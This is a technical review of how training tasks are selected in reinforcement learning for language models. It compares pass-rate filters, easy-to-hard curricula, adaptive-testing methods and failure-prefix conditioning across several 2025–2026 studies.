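Dropping only the uniform groups, as dynamic sampling does, added 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came from also dropping groups with very few successes or very few failures. The filtered runs passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score in fewer steps and less time, even though they generated extra rollouts.

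The narrowest filter did no better than the wider ones on the benchmarks, and Bae and colleagues found that it could make training take longer overall. With only 16 rollouts, it also rejects many tasks by chance. A task with a true pass rate of 0.5 gets seven, eight or nine successes only 55% of the time. The experiment therefore supports avoiding extreme pass rates but gives little reason to aim for exactly one half.

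Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. When Bae and colleagues dropped only the all-correct groups, the 3B model's average fell to 24.2, and when they dropped only the all-wrong groups, it fell to 24.9, although dropping both raised it. They think balancing rewarded and penalised attempts helps. But uniform groups provide no signal about correctness, so it's hard to see why removing one kind should lower the average. Random variation of a point or two would explain the drops. The training also rewarded correct formatting and language, so the model may have learned something other than correctness from some of the removed groups.

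The benchmark scores are also noisy. With the 0.1 to 0.9 filter, nearly all of the 2.1-point gain came from a 10-point rise on AIME, a mathematics competition, which is three more correct answers on a 30-question test. The evidence for the 0.3 to 0.7 filter is more convincing because its gain came mainly from three larger benchmarks, and the 7B model also improved with the same limits.

Filtering once before training worked less well than filtering during training. Bae and colleagues kept problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, measured with either the starting model or a stronger 7B model. The averages were 26.3 with the starting model's pass rates and 28.4 with the stronger model's, compared with 29.8 when they applied the same limits during training. Sorting the selected problems from easy to hard brought no clear benefit (26.7 and 27.8).

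The stronger model probably did better as a guide because its ability was between the policy's at the start and end of training, so the problems it solved about half the time were ones that would suit the policy as it improved. A filter that runs throughout training adjusts to the policy automatically. Bae and colleagues kept the filter's limits constant, and the average difficulty for the policy stayed at about 0.5 throughout the run. When they tested fixed checkpoints on the same batches, later batches proved harder, which showed that the filter had produced an easy-to-hard curriculum without a schedule.

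### Easy, medium and hard tasks compared

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training sets of different difficulty rather than filters. The researchers sorted mathematics problems into sets by how often the starting model solved them in eight rollouts, then trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each set. Medium problems produced the largest gains of any single set. Easy problems produced smaller but steady gains, and hard problems, which the starting model failed all eight times, produced the smallest.

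However, training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on medium ones alone or on the full set. The researchers also trained on every problem that the starting model solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Performance almost always improved as they allowed more attempts, which added harder problems but also made the set larger, so either change could explain the improvement. Both results suggest that a pool can be too narrow when the developer selects it only once. Bae and colleagues' narrow filters had less of this problem because they drew from the whole pool at every step.

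To find out why hard problems did so badly, the researchers trained models on single problems, ten from each difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Training on a hard problem could clearly improve accuracy or lower it below the starting model's. In one case, the model was rewarded for answering a geometry problem correctly without any reasoning. A lucky guess like this can change the policy a lot when it is the only success in its group.

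They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, to examine changes inside the models. Training on easy problems mainly strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those linked to deliberate reasoning. Hard problems strengthened reasoning features but weakened computation features. Medium problems strengthened both. This fits the benchmark results, though the feature changes may reflect the improvement without causing it.

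Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, ran a similar test on programming. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 3,036 problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard, with three random seeds for each set. Easy problems produced the fastest early gains. Medium problems produced similar or better results overall, and better results on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. With hard problems, the model learned much more slowly and did worse on programming, although it remained competitive on mathematics.

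They then varied the order of training on a larger set:

| Order of training | Result |
|---|---|
| All levels mixed throughout | Easy problems dominated learning |
| Easy to hard | Fast progress, but weaker on harder problems |
| Medium, then easier problems | More balanced, with better scores on medium problems |
| Hard to easy | Slower, with much more variation between seeds |

Sancaktar and colleagues had expected that starting with easy problems might waste the early period when the model's outputs are most varied, since that variety declines during training. The results are consistent with this. But in the third row, progress on medium and hard problems levelled off, and sometimes reversed, once training moved to the easier ones. They say it is still unclear whether this order is better than training on medium problems alone.

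They also tested whether a model learns a hard problem more easily after practising simpler versions of it. They built 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version of one problem, and compared them with unrelated problems of matching difficulty. Under both easy-to-hard schedules they tried, the chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but the differences on benchmarks were marginal. A higher solve rate on the training pool is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum has taught the model something general.

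### Training on problems the model almost never solves

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concentrated on harder problems to raise pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training on tasks the model already solves about half the time can hardly improve this measure.

They gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and recorded when the first correct answer appeared. The average position of that answer set the difficulty level:

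| Level | Average position of first correct answer | Approximate pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | High |
| Medium | 2 to 8 | 12% to 50% |
| Hard | 9 to 32 | 3% to 12% |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 | 0.4% to 3% |
| Beyond | None within 256 | Below about 0.4% |

Cai and colleagues measured every problem again before each of the three training rounds. In each round, a teacher model wrote worked solutions for ten Frontier and ten Beyond problems, and the model being trained first learned to imitate these. It then trained with GRPO on a selected range of levels. The selection rule favoured the two hardest levels but kept enough problems that the model could solve at least occasionally. If Beyond problems dominated the pool, the range widened to include easier ones.

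The table averages their results for five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 49.0 |
| After ordinary RLVR | 12.8 | 48.5 |
| After the curriculum | 17.5 | 58.8 |

Ordinary training made the models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems they could solve in 256 attempts. The curriculum improved both measures. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary training gave higher single-attempt accuracy than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks and tied on the third.

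This experiment changed the choice of problems and added worked solutions at the same time, so we can't tell how much the choice of problems contributed. It added only twenty solutions per round, but they were for problems the model rarely or never solved, where ordinary training has little to reinforce.

The measurement also takes a lot of compute. A problem that the model never solves takes 768 attempts per round, as many as 48 groups of 16. An easy problem takes only three if the software stops at the first correct answer. The method therefore needs far more attempts for the problems it is meant to find than for those the policy has mastered.

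### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. A problem with a 5% pass rate is hard by Cai and colleagues' definition. In the study that used eight rollouts, the same problem would fall into the hard set about two times in three and into the medium set otherwise. Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty with 32 attempts by a 120-billion-parameter model, so a problem they call medium may be quite hard for the 8-billion-parameter model they trained.

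All of these experiments support leaving out problems that the policy always or never solves, unless it gets other help with the unsolved ones. The dispute is about tasks with pass rates of roughly 5% to 30%.

At a pass rate of 5%, most groups of eight rollouts are uniform, and most of the mixed ones have only one success, which may be a lucky guess. A group of 128 is almost always mixed and has about six successes, so the update doesn't depend on one rollout. Microsoft AI can therefore use tasks that would be mostly wasted in smaller groups.

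The choice of task pool also depends on how success is measured. Bae and colleagues judged models on a single attempt, whereas Cai and colleagues looked mainly at results over 256 attempts. A developer who wants a reliable model can therefore reasonably choose a different pool from one who wants a model that solves new problems.

Model size may also matter, but the evidence is limited. The comparisons of difficulty described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, whereas Beam and MAI-Thinking-1 have hundreds of billions or more. In Bae and colleagues' experiment, the 0.3 to 0.7 filter raised the 3B model's score by 3.8 points and the 7B model's by 2.2. Larger models may need filtering less, or the pool may just have contained more suitable tasks for one model than for the other. Large developers also use different group sizes, verifiers and task pools from these experiments,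 so their preference for hard tasks can't establish whether model size matters.

For single-attempt accuracy with groups of about 16 rollouts, pass-rate limits of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 have the best support. They performed about as well as narrower limits and required discarding far fewer rollouts. Including harder tasks is reasonable when groups are larger, or when the goal is to solve problems that the model currently almost never solves.

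### Lost breadth and forgetting

A pass-rate filter can change the mix of skills in a pool, even though it doesn't select tasks by subject. Suppose a pool has 1,000 algebra tasks and 1,000 geometry tasks, and the policy has mastered 900 of the algebra tasks and 300 of the geometry tasks. Removing the mastered tasks leaves 100 in algebra and 700 in geometry, so algebra falls from half of the pool to an eighth. The remaining algebra tasks may also be unusual. Developers can correct the balance afterwards. Reflection both filtered its software engineering tasks and balanced them across programming languages and repositories.

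The variety of tasks seems to matter more than their number. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained a model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems, progress levelled off early both times. They also compared 20,000 synthetic problems of one kind with 5,000 of each of four kinds, such as writing a program from examples or predicting a program's output. The varied set gave significantly better results on mathematics and a higher chance of solving a programming problem in ten attempts, though single-attempt accuracy on programming was slightly lower. A filter that removes 80% of a pool may therefore do little harm unless it removes a whole kind of task.

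A policy may also lose ability on tasks that are removed from training. In the Arctic-SWE experiment, the smaller model lost some of its ability on retired tasks, while the larger one lost almost none. Beam's much larger training run provides related evidence. For about a quarter of the run, Reflection trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its scores on software engineering benchmarks held steady. Reflection then trained it only on software engineering for another 13% of the run, and its scores on the science and coding benchmarks did not decline.

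Some skills even improved without direct practice. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while it trained on no search tasks. These results suggest that a large model can stop training on a subject for a while without getting worse at it, at least when it keeps practising related skills. They don't show whether Beam still solves the tasks that Reflection had removed as too easy, because benchmark scores can stay level while a model stops solving some tasks and starts solving others.

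Cai and colleagues' results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters show how gains can hide such losses. Before training, the model failed to solve 170 test problems within 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, it solved 90 of these but still failed on 101 problems in total, so 21 of the failures were on problems it had solved before. Some of these 21 may be due to chance, since a problem that the model solves once in 300 attempts can easily go unsolved in 256. Forgetting also isn't specific to filtering. Ordinary training did much worse with the same model, lowering its pass@256 on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 73.6% to 55.4%.

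## Can adaptive testing choose training tasks better than a filter?

A pass-rate filter generates rollouts for each task, then discards the tasks whose rollouts all pass or all fail. An adaptive test instead predicts which question will be most informative and presents only that one. If the same approach worked for training tasks, developers could avoid generating the rollouts that a filter throws away.

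Adaptive testing suits tasks whose difficulty the developer can set directly, such as generated puzzles. It has brought small gains over simpler rules for choosing among existing tasks, and in one experiment choosing tasks at random scored higher than every selection rule tested.

### How an adaptive test chooses questions

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) gives each test-taker different questions, depending on their answers so far. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe ATLAS, a version for language models. It has six parts:

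1. **Item bank.** ATLAS uses the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models to estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor. It drops items that more than 95% of the models pass, and items that barely correlate with the total score.
2. **Starting estimate.** The test assumes an ability of θ = 0 and begins with the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
3. **Choice of item.** After each answer, ATLAS calculates the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate of θ. It picks one at random from the five highest.
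4. **Update.** It combines all the answers so far with an assumption about how abilities are spread, and takes the average of the resulting distribution as the new estimate.
5. **Limit on use.** The random pick among five items keeps the same few items from appearing in every test. Item exposure, the share of tests in which an item appears, stayed below 12%.
6. **Stopping rule.** The test ends when the standard error of θ falls below a threshold such as 0.1, but never before 30 items or after 500.

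Suppose abilities follow a standard normal distribution and every item has a discrimination of 2 and no guessing. If a model passes a first item of difficulty 0, its estimated ability θ rises from 0 to about 0.6. If it then fails an item of difficulty 0.6, the estimate drops to about 0.2, and the next item will have a difficulty near 0.2.

On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items from a benchmark of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. When these estimates were converted back to accuracy, the two methods were about equally precise (average errors of 2.0 and 2.4 percentage points), so the main benefit was a shorter test.

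The standard error of 0.1 was too optimistic here. If errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the average absolute error would be about 0.08, half of ATLAS's. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, each item has to supply about 2.4 units of information, which requires a discrimination above 3. An adaptive test selects the items with the highest fitted discriminations, and those values shrink on new data, as the safety benchmarks showed.

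### What carries over to training

Most parts of an adaptive test have a rough counterpart in training:

| Adaptive test | Training |
|---|---|
| Calibrated item bank | Pass rates from other models or earlier checkpoints |
| Starting estimate | Rollouts by the starting policy |
| Most informative item | Task with a pass rate near one half |
| Update of ability | Recent rewards, with less weight on older ones |
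| Limit on use | Cap on how often a task returns |
| Stopping rule | None |

Adaptive testing's stopping rule has no counterpart in training because a policy may still have plenty to learn even when its ability is well known. Older rewards count for less because each training step changes the policy.

Adaptive testing's method of choosing items only partly carries over to training. An adaptive test selects items with high discrimination, but as we saw earlier, these don't necessarily teach more, and they saturate sooner. A test also picks one item at a time, while a training step may need more than a hundred tasks at once. The hundred tasks with the best individual scores may be nearly identical.

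Researchers used item response theory to build curricula before RLVR became common. Lalor and Yu (2020) estimated the difficulty of training examples from many models' answers. They re-estimated the learner's ability at every pass through the data and trained only on examples no harder than that ability. This was supervised learning, where a model can still learn from an easy example by becoming more confident in the right answer. The same rule would keep all the saturated tasks under GRPO.

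*Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators* (Tio and Varakantham, 2023) applied the theory to reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Its model estimates an agent's ability and generates an environment of matching difficulty, so the developer doesn't need to find a suitable one in a fixed pool.

### ZAYA1-8B and adjustable puzzles

The AI company Zyphra used a similar approach for ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, about 700 million of them active for each token. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-step training stage on RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 programs, called environments, that generate puzzles and check the answers. Each environment has a difficulty setting, d.

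The settings aren't comparable across environments. The model could solve some environments at settings above 100 and rarely solved others even at 0. Before training, Zyphra therefore searched for the setting in each environment that would give a pass rate of one half. It modelled the pass rate with a logistic curve:

p = σ(−(d − μ) / s)

Here μ is the setting at which the policy succeeds half the time, and s determines how gradually success falls as puzzles get harder. In item response theory, d is the item's difficulty, μ is the policy's ability in that environment, and 1/s is the discrimination.

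The search uses Thompson sampling, which makes each choice by drawing at random from the current beliefs about the unknown quantities, so it also tries plausible settings that aren't the best guess. The software starts with a set of equally weighted candidate pairs of μ and s. It draws one pair in proportion to the weights and sets d to that pair's μ, where the pair predicts a 50% pass rate. Occasionally it targets another pass rate between 25% and 75% to learn more about the shape of the curve. The frozen model then attempts a puzzle at that setting several times. Finally, the software multiplies each pair's weight by the probability that the pair had given to the observed number of successes.

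For example, suppose there are two equally weighted candidates, μ = 4 and μ = 6, both with s = 2. The software draws the first and sets d = 4. The predicted pass rate is 0.50 under the first candidate and 0.73 under the second. If 11 of 16 rollouts succeed, that result is 2.9 times as likely under the second candidate, so its weight rises from 50% to 75%. The next puzzle will probably have d = 6.

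Once training starts, a simpler rule adjusts the setting. It goes up by one when more than 70% of a group succeeds and down by one when the whole group fails. This rule uses only the rollouts that training already generates. With Zyphra's groups of 16, the setting rarely changes when the true pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.5. It goes up after about 4% of groups at 0.5 and down after about 3% at 0.2, so an environment can stay anywhere in this range for a long time.

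That may be no disadvantage, because Zyphra's reason for starting at 50% doesn't quite fit its training algorithm. Washbourne and colleagues chose 50% because the logistic curve has its highest Fisher information there. But they divide each advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation, which gives more weight to hard tasks. The squared advantages in a group with four successes out of 16 then add up to three times as much as in a group with eight. So the tasks that are most informative for measuring the policy are easier than those that produce the largest advantages.

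The calibration probably takes much less compute than training. If each environment needed ten groups, the search would take 64,000 rollouts, while 400 training steps with 128 groups of 16 take about 819,000. We don't know how much the calibration helped, because Washbourne and colleagues compare the model only before and after all of its reinforcement learning and report no tests of individual stages.

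### Adjusting hints

SEELE, the method by Li and colleagues that fits a curve to decide how much of a worked solution to reveal, makes ordinary problems adjustable in a similar way. It divides each problem's 32 rollouts into four rounds, the first of which starts with an almost complete solution as the hint in case the policy is very weak. The first two rounds often miss the target pass rate of 50%, but the third and fourth come close. The software also stores the final hint length as the starting point for the next pass through the data. The search takes no extra rollouts because all 32 go into the update.

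Li and colleagues tested how much the fitted curve matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with other ways of choosing the hint length. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Hint length | Average score |
|---|---|
| No hint (ordinary GRPO) | 24.2 |
| Always the shortest of four lengths | 24.0 |
| Always one of the three longer lengths | 31.5 to 31.7 |
| Random | 32.1 |
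| Chosen with a straight-line fit | 33.1 |
| Chosen with the item response curve | 34.2 |

Hints of random length account for 7.9 of the 10 points that SEELE gained over GRPO. Choosing the hint length with a straight line added one more point, and replacing the line with an item response curve added another 1.1. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, SEELE's total gain over GRPO was only 3.3 points.

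These results also come from conditions that favour hints, because a 7-billion-parameter model had failed every training problem. A hint can only make a problem easier, so SEELE offers nothing for saturated tasks. Li and colleagues note that the method becomes ordinary GRPO once the model no longer needs hints.

### Following recent rewards

AdaRFT, which Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, chooses from a fixed pool. Each problem has a difficulty score from 0 to 100, and the software maintains a target difficulty T for the policy. Each batch consists of the problems whose scores are closest to T. After the update, T changes according to the batch's average reward R:

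new T = T + η tanh(α(R − β))

The target reward β is 0.5, η limits the size of a step, and α sets how strongly T reacts to the reward. With η = 10 and α = 2, for example, an average reward of 0.8 raises T by 5.4 points. T corresponds to θ in an adaptive test, but the software adjusts it without fitting a statistical model.

Shi and colleagues report that AdaRFT cut training time by up to half and that a target reward of 0.5 worked best. AdaRFT needs no rollouts during training beyond those in the batch. Most of the extra computation happens before training, because they scored each problem with 128 attempts by a separate 7-billion-parameter model, which adds up to 1.28 million rollouts for a pool of 10,000 problems.

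They suggest that fewer attempts would be enough, since scores based on 64 attempts were within 0.05 of the pass rate over all 128 more than 90% of the time. But they drew the 64 from those same 128 attempts, which inflates the agreement. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, the score from 64 new attempts would be within 0.05 of that rate only about 60% of the time.

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to rate each problem's difficulty. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with the pass rate, about the same as difficulty levels assigned by people (−0.34). Both correlations are negative, as expected, but weak. Such ratings can separate easy problems from hard ones across a large pool, but they can't be used to determine whether a particular problem has a pass rate of 0.5 or 0.9.

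### Predicting the pass rate

Other methods predict each task's pass rate from the results of earlier training steps. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure, called model-predictive task sampling. At each step, a small model learns from the latest tasks and their rewards, then predicts the pass rates of a large set of candidate tasks. The policy trains on the candidates whose predicted pass rates are closest to a target, usually 50%, and generates no rollouts for the rest.

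Prompt Curriculum Learning follows this procedure with a prediction model trained alongside the policy. DEPO also estimates difficulty before generating rollouts and skips tasks that seem too easy or too hard. ZPD Detector is closer to psychometrics because it uses the Rasch model to match tasks to the learner's estimated ability. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks slightly beyond what a learner can do alone.

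All such predictions are slightly out of date, because they rely on rewards from the policy before its latest update. Wen and colleagues show that the prediction error has two parts. One comes from having few results to learn from, and shrinks with more data. The other comes from the change in the policy, and more data can't reduce it. Its upper limit is proportional to the learning rate. An update may even make the harder of two tasks the easier one.

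Their solution is to train the predictor to use the results of one batch to predict those of the next, with more weight on recent batches. They compared this approach with other methods by training a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy on two test sets.

| Task selection | Harder test | Mixed test |
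|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 73.8 |
| Prompt Curriculum Learning | 51.0 | 72.8 |
| MoPPS (separate estimate for each task) | 52.9 | 73.9 |
| GRESO (skips tasks with a history of uniform groups) | 53.8 | 73.8 |
| One-step-ahead prediction | 55.7 | 75.1 |

Prompt Curriculum Learning scored slightly lower than random selection, so predicting difficulty did not help by itself. The comparison used only one puzzle and one small model, which isn't enough to rank these methods, and researchers often tune their own method better than the ones they test it against. It also didn't include a run that filters groups after generating them, so it can't show whether prediction beats a filter.

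### When random tasks did better

*A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against careful selection. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, on program-generated geometry, chart, table and counting problems. The initial pool had 500 tasks. After every 100 updates, the software could replace the whole pool with 400 unused tasks.

In two of the five runs, a detector triggered replacement of the pool when the number of tasks still producing nonzero advantages fell to 85% or less of its value two windows earlier, or when accuracy on the pool had risen by at least ten points. The runs also differed in how they chose new tasks. "Frontier" selection tests the model on separate problems, finds the easiest level the model doesn't yet solve reliably, and draws tasks from around that level. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks.

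| When the pool changes | Choice of new tasks | New tasks | After 6 windows | After 8 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Random | 800 | 60.40 | 61.05 |
| Detector | Frontier | 800 | 59.83 | 59.59 |
| Every two windows | Frontier | 1,200 | 59.91 | 59.89 |
| Every window | Difficulty follows accuracy | 3,200 | 59.74 | 60.64 |
| Never | None | 0 | 58.35 | Stopped early |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because their runs share the same detector and first three windows. Random selection finished 1.45 points ahead. The detector showed no clear advantage. With frontier selection, it did slightly worse than a fixed schedule, and in the winning run it happened to replace the pool every three windows.

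In a separate set of four-window runs, Liu and colleagues replaced the pool after every window and compared seven selection rules with a random draw, which scored 60.29. A rule that kept only tasks the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, as a pass-rate filter would, scored 1.90 points lower than the random draw. Choosing tasks that the model always failed lowered the score by 2.40 points. Rules that adjusted the difficulty gradually scored between 0.05 and 0.82 points lower. Spreading the tasks over all difficulty levels also lowered the score, by 1.19 points, even though this rule doesn't target any particular difficulty, so some of these gaps may come from changes in the mix of tasks, or from chance.

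### Why random selection won

Liu and colleagues offer three explanations, which they based on training logs and didn't test separately. One is that selection removed tasks that the model couldn't finish within the length limit. The reward included a penalty for exceeding the limit, so the model learned from these tasks to finish in time. After eight windows, the length limit cut off 4.2% of benchmark answers from the model trained on random tasks, compared with 8.1% from the model trained with frontier selection.

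Selection also changed the mix of answer types in the pool. One rule, which favoured certain kinds of failure, left no multiple-choice questions, while the random pool had 222. But this can't explain every case where selection did worse than random, because the rule that kept tasks with one to seven successes left 227 multiple-choice questions and still did worse.

The third explanation is that the random pools never ran out of useful tasks. In the run that drew a new pool every window, 180 to 209 tasks per window produced a learning signal, with no decline after the second window. Selection has less room to improve on a random draw when nearly half of the drawn tasks are already useful.

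Some tasks also seemed harder than they were. The model often wrote the value of a multiple-choice option in the answer box when the verifier required its letter, and got no reward. Among the first 12,000 candidate tasks, a strict grader marked 317 wrong at least three times as often as a lenient one did, and 311 of these were multiple-choice geometry questions. In an earlier sample of 6,000 candidates, 39% of the geometry answers had hit the length limit. A selection rule based only on pass rates can't distinguish these tasks from ones that require better reasoning.

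The result is limited evidence against selection in general. The researchers ran each setup only once, and they treat a difference of 0.79 points between two models as within training noise. The random draws also weren't completely random, because each kind of problem had a fixed share of the pool. All the runs used dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups during training, so the experiment compared a filter alone with a filter plus a selection rule and found no benefit from adding the rule.

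Much of the benchmark improvement also came from finishing more answers. The winning run gained 3.27 points over its starting checkpoint. Questions that the model finished answering both before and after training contributed −0.71 points, and the rest contributed +3.98. The comparison may largely measure which pool best trains a model to stop in time. On a second model, MiMo-VL-7B, random selection scored only 0.02 and 0.18 points higher than the two other refresh methods, even though those methods used tasks chosen for Qwen.

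### When estimating difficulty is worth the cost

Predicting difficulty can save at most the rollouts that a filter would waste. If 70% of random groups are uniform, a filter generates 3.3 groups for each one it keeps. Predictions that raise the share of mixed groups from 30% to 60% would reduce this to 1.7, saving about 13 rollouts per usable group with groups of eight. Difficulty scores that require 128 rollouts per task, like those in AdaRFT, would then save as many rollouts as they used after about ten usable groups per task. If only 30% of groups are uniform and predictions raise the mixed share from 70% to 80%, this would take about 90 usable groups per task. Developers can spread the initial rollouts over several runs by reusing the scores.

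Long rollouts make prediction more useful, but only if the estimates come from rollouts that training needs anyway. In ZAYA1-8B's puzzle stage, a response was around 50,000 tokens long, so each avoided rollout saved a lot of computation. Measuring thousands of separate problems in advance would have taken just as much computation per rollout. Asking the model to predict its own failures would take less, but when Liu and colleagues tried this with four models, the predictions were no better than chance.

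Adjustable difficulty requires fewer estimates because one curve covers an unlimited supply of puzzles. Zyphra had to estimate 400 curves, while a pool of 10,000 unrelated problems needs 10,000 estimates. The software can also generate a new puzzle at the right level, whereas a fixed pool may have few suitable tasks left.

Estimates stay accurate longer when the policy changes slowly. A Rasch task with a 50% pass rate still gives mostly mixed groups after θ rises by one unit, but not after it rises by three. If all pass rates follow the same Rasch curve, the developer can correct for this change by updating a single number, such as AdaRFT's target. If training changes the tasks' order of difficulty, the developer has to measure them again.

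Calibration on older models has a similar problem. When ATLAS calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, which is still accurate enough to rank models roughly. A policy in training may differ more from the calibration models than those later models did, especially if it becomes stronger than all of the calibration models.

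### Narrow pools and repeated tasks

Choosing tasks by difficulty alone can narrow the pool without anyone noticing, as happened with the multiple-choice questions in A-RSI. Test designers address this with content balancing, which reserves a share of the test for each topic. A-RSI did the same in training by fixing the shares for geometry, charts, tables and counting. Zyphra's software gave priority to the environments it had used least, which kept easily adjusted puzzles from crowding out the others.

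Rules that always choose the tasks closest to a target can also repeat tasks too often. If the target doesn't change and nothing limits reuse, the next batch will be identical. The policy may then memorise the answers, which raises the average reward and therefore the target, without making the policy better at new problems. New tasks at the higher level will be too hard, and the target will have to be lowered again.

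The amount of task reuse that harms training varies. In A-RSI's main experiment, the run that kept its original 500 tasks stopped improving, and the software eventually halted it because too many groups were uniform. In an earlier experiment, a run with a fixed pool of 300 tasks raised its benchmark average from 57.3 to 58.7 between the seventh and eleventh windows. It scored higher at every point than a run that replaced 225 of the 300 tasks every two windows.

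## What can a model still learn from tasks it already solves?

A policy that solves a task 97% of the time still sometimes fails, and it can learn from those failures if they occur often enough during training. Researchers have changed where rollouts start, which rollouts share a group, how the policy samples tokens, how advantages are calculated, and what earns a reward. In experiments with small models, exposing the policy to wrong reasoning has raised average benchmark scores by up to about four points over ordinary training on the same solved tasks. Methods that only force advantages away from zero have been less reliable.

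### Starting from a wrong attempt

Kim and colleagues introduced failure-prefix conditioning, which starts rollouts partway through one of the policy's own failed attempts. Suppose the policy solves the café problem (7 crates of 12 bottles, minus 59 bottles) 97% of the time.

1. The policy makes 128 rollouts. There is a 98% chance that at least one fails. Say it works out 7 × 12 as 74 and answers 15.
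2. The software cuts this failed rollout at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. This gives nine openings, called prefixes.
3. The policy completes each prefix 32 times. It might nearly always recover from the shortest prefix, almost never from the longest, and half the time from the 40% prefix, which ends just after the slip.
4. The software keeps the prefix with a pass rate closest to 50% and adds it to the problem's prompt.
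5. GRPO trains on the new prompt as usual. The updates apply only to what the policy writes after the prefix.

The chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures rises from about 22% to 99%, according to the earlier mixed-group formula. Each mixed group now lets training compare rollouts in which the model notices the slip with rollouts in which it builds on it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and the MATH problems described earlier, with groups of 16. The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

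| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| 2,147 saturated problems | 40.7 |
| 2,898 unsaturated problems | 41.7 |
| 2,147 new problems, solved about half the time | 44.0 |
| Saturated problems with wrong prefixes | 44.5 |
| Wrong prefixes plus unsaturated problems | 42.3 |

The wrong prefixes made the solved problems about as useful as new ones of medium difficulty. The half-point difference between them means little, because the new problems reached 44.4 when Kim and colleagues allowed longer responses. Adding the unsaturated problems lowered the score, which is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of these problems soon became saturated too. The drop is a practical weakness, because developers would normally want to train on both kinds of problem.

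The exact pass rate hardly mattered. Prefixes chosen for a pass rate of 25% or 75% gave 44.2 and 43.9, and cutting every failed rollout in half gave 44.3. Cutting rollouts in half also avoids the 1.94 billion tokens that the policy generated to choose prefixes. Finding the failures took another 3.32 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues could reduce that to 0.64 billion by making 16 rollouts per problem first and continuing only on problems with no failures. Training for 1,200 steps took about 480 GPU-hours.

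The search takes more rollouts as the policy improves, since a policy with a pass rate of 0.999 fails only once in a thousand. The method also did not help on the 2,455 problems that the model never failed in 128 attempts.

Old failures also become less useful. With the same prefixes, the average score peaked at 44.5 after 600 steps. When Kim and colleagues collected new failures from that checkpoint and trained for 600 more steps, the score reached 45.0, a small gain from a single run.

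### Better recovery, less trust in good openings

The model may have learned to solve problems better from the start, or it may have learned only to recover from mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong or correct attempts and measured how often it then reached the right answer.

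| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on saturated problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Trained on new medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on wrong prefixes (50% pass rate) | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained on wrong prefixes (cut in half) | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on medium problems improved accuracy without a prefix about as much as failure-prefix conditioning did, but it didn't improve recovery from wrong prefixes. Failure-prefix conditioning therefore teaches recovery as a specific skill. It also made the models benefit less from a good start, probably because every prefix they saw in training led toward a wrong answer. Each model continued its own attempts, so recovery may have differed partly because the models made different kinds of mistakes.

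### Steering groups toward a 50% pass rate

Prefix sampling, developed by Zhu and colleagues, collects prefixes during training instead of searching for them beforehand. What the software does with a group of eight depends on the number of successes:

| Successes | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | Discard the group |
| 1 or 2 | Train on it, and start a new group from the opening of a successful rollout |
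| 3 to 5 | Train on it |
| 6 or 7 | Train on it, and start a new group from the opening of a failed rollout |

Prefixes start at half the length of a rollout. The software then adjusts their length separately for tasks with each success count (one, two, six and seven) to keep the new groups' average pass rate near 50%.

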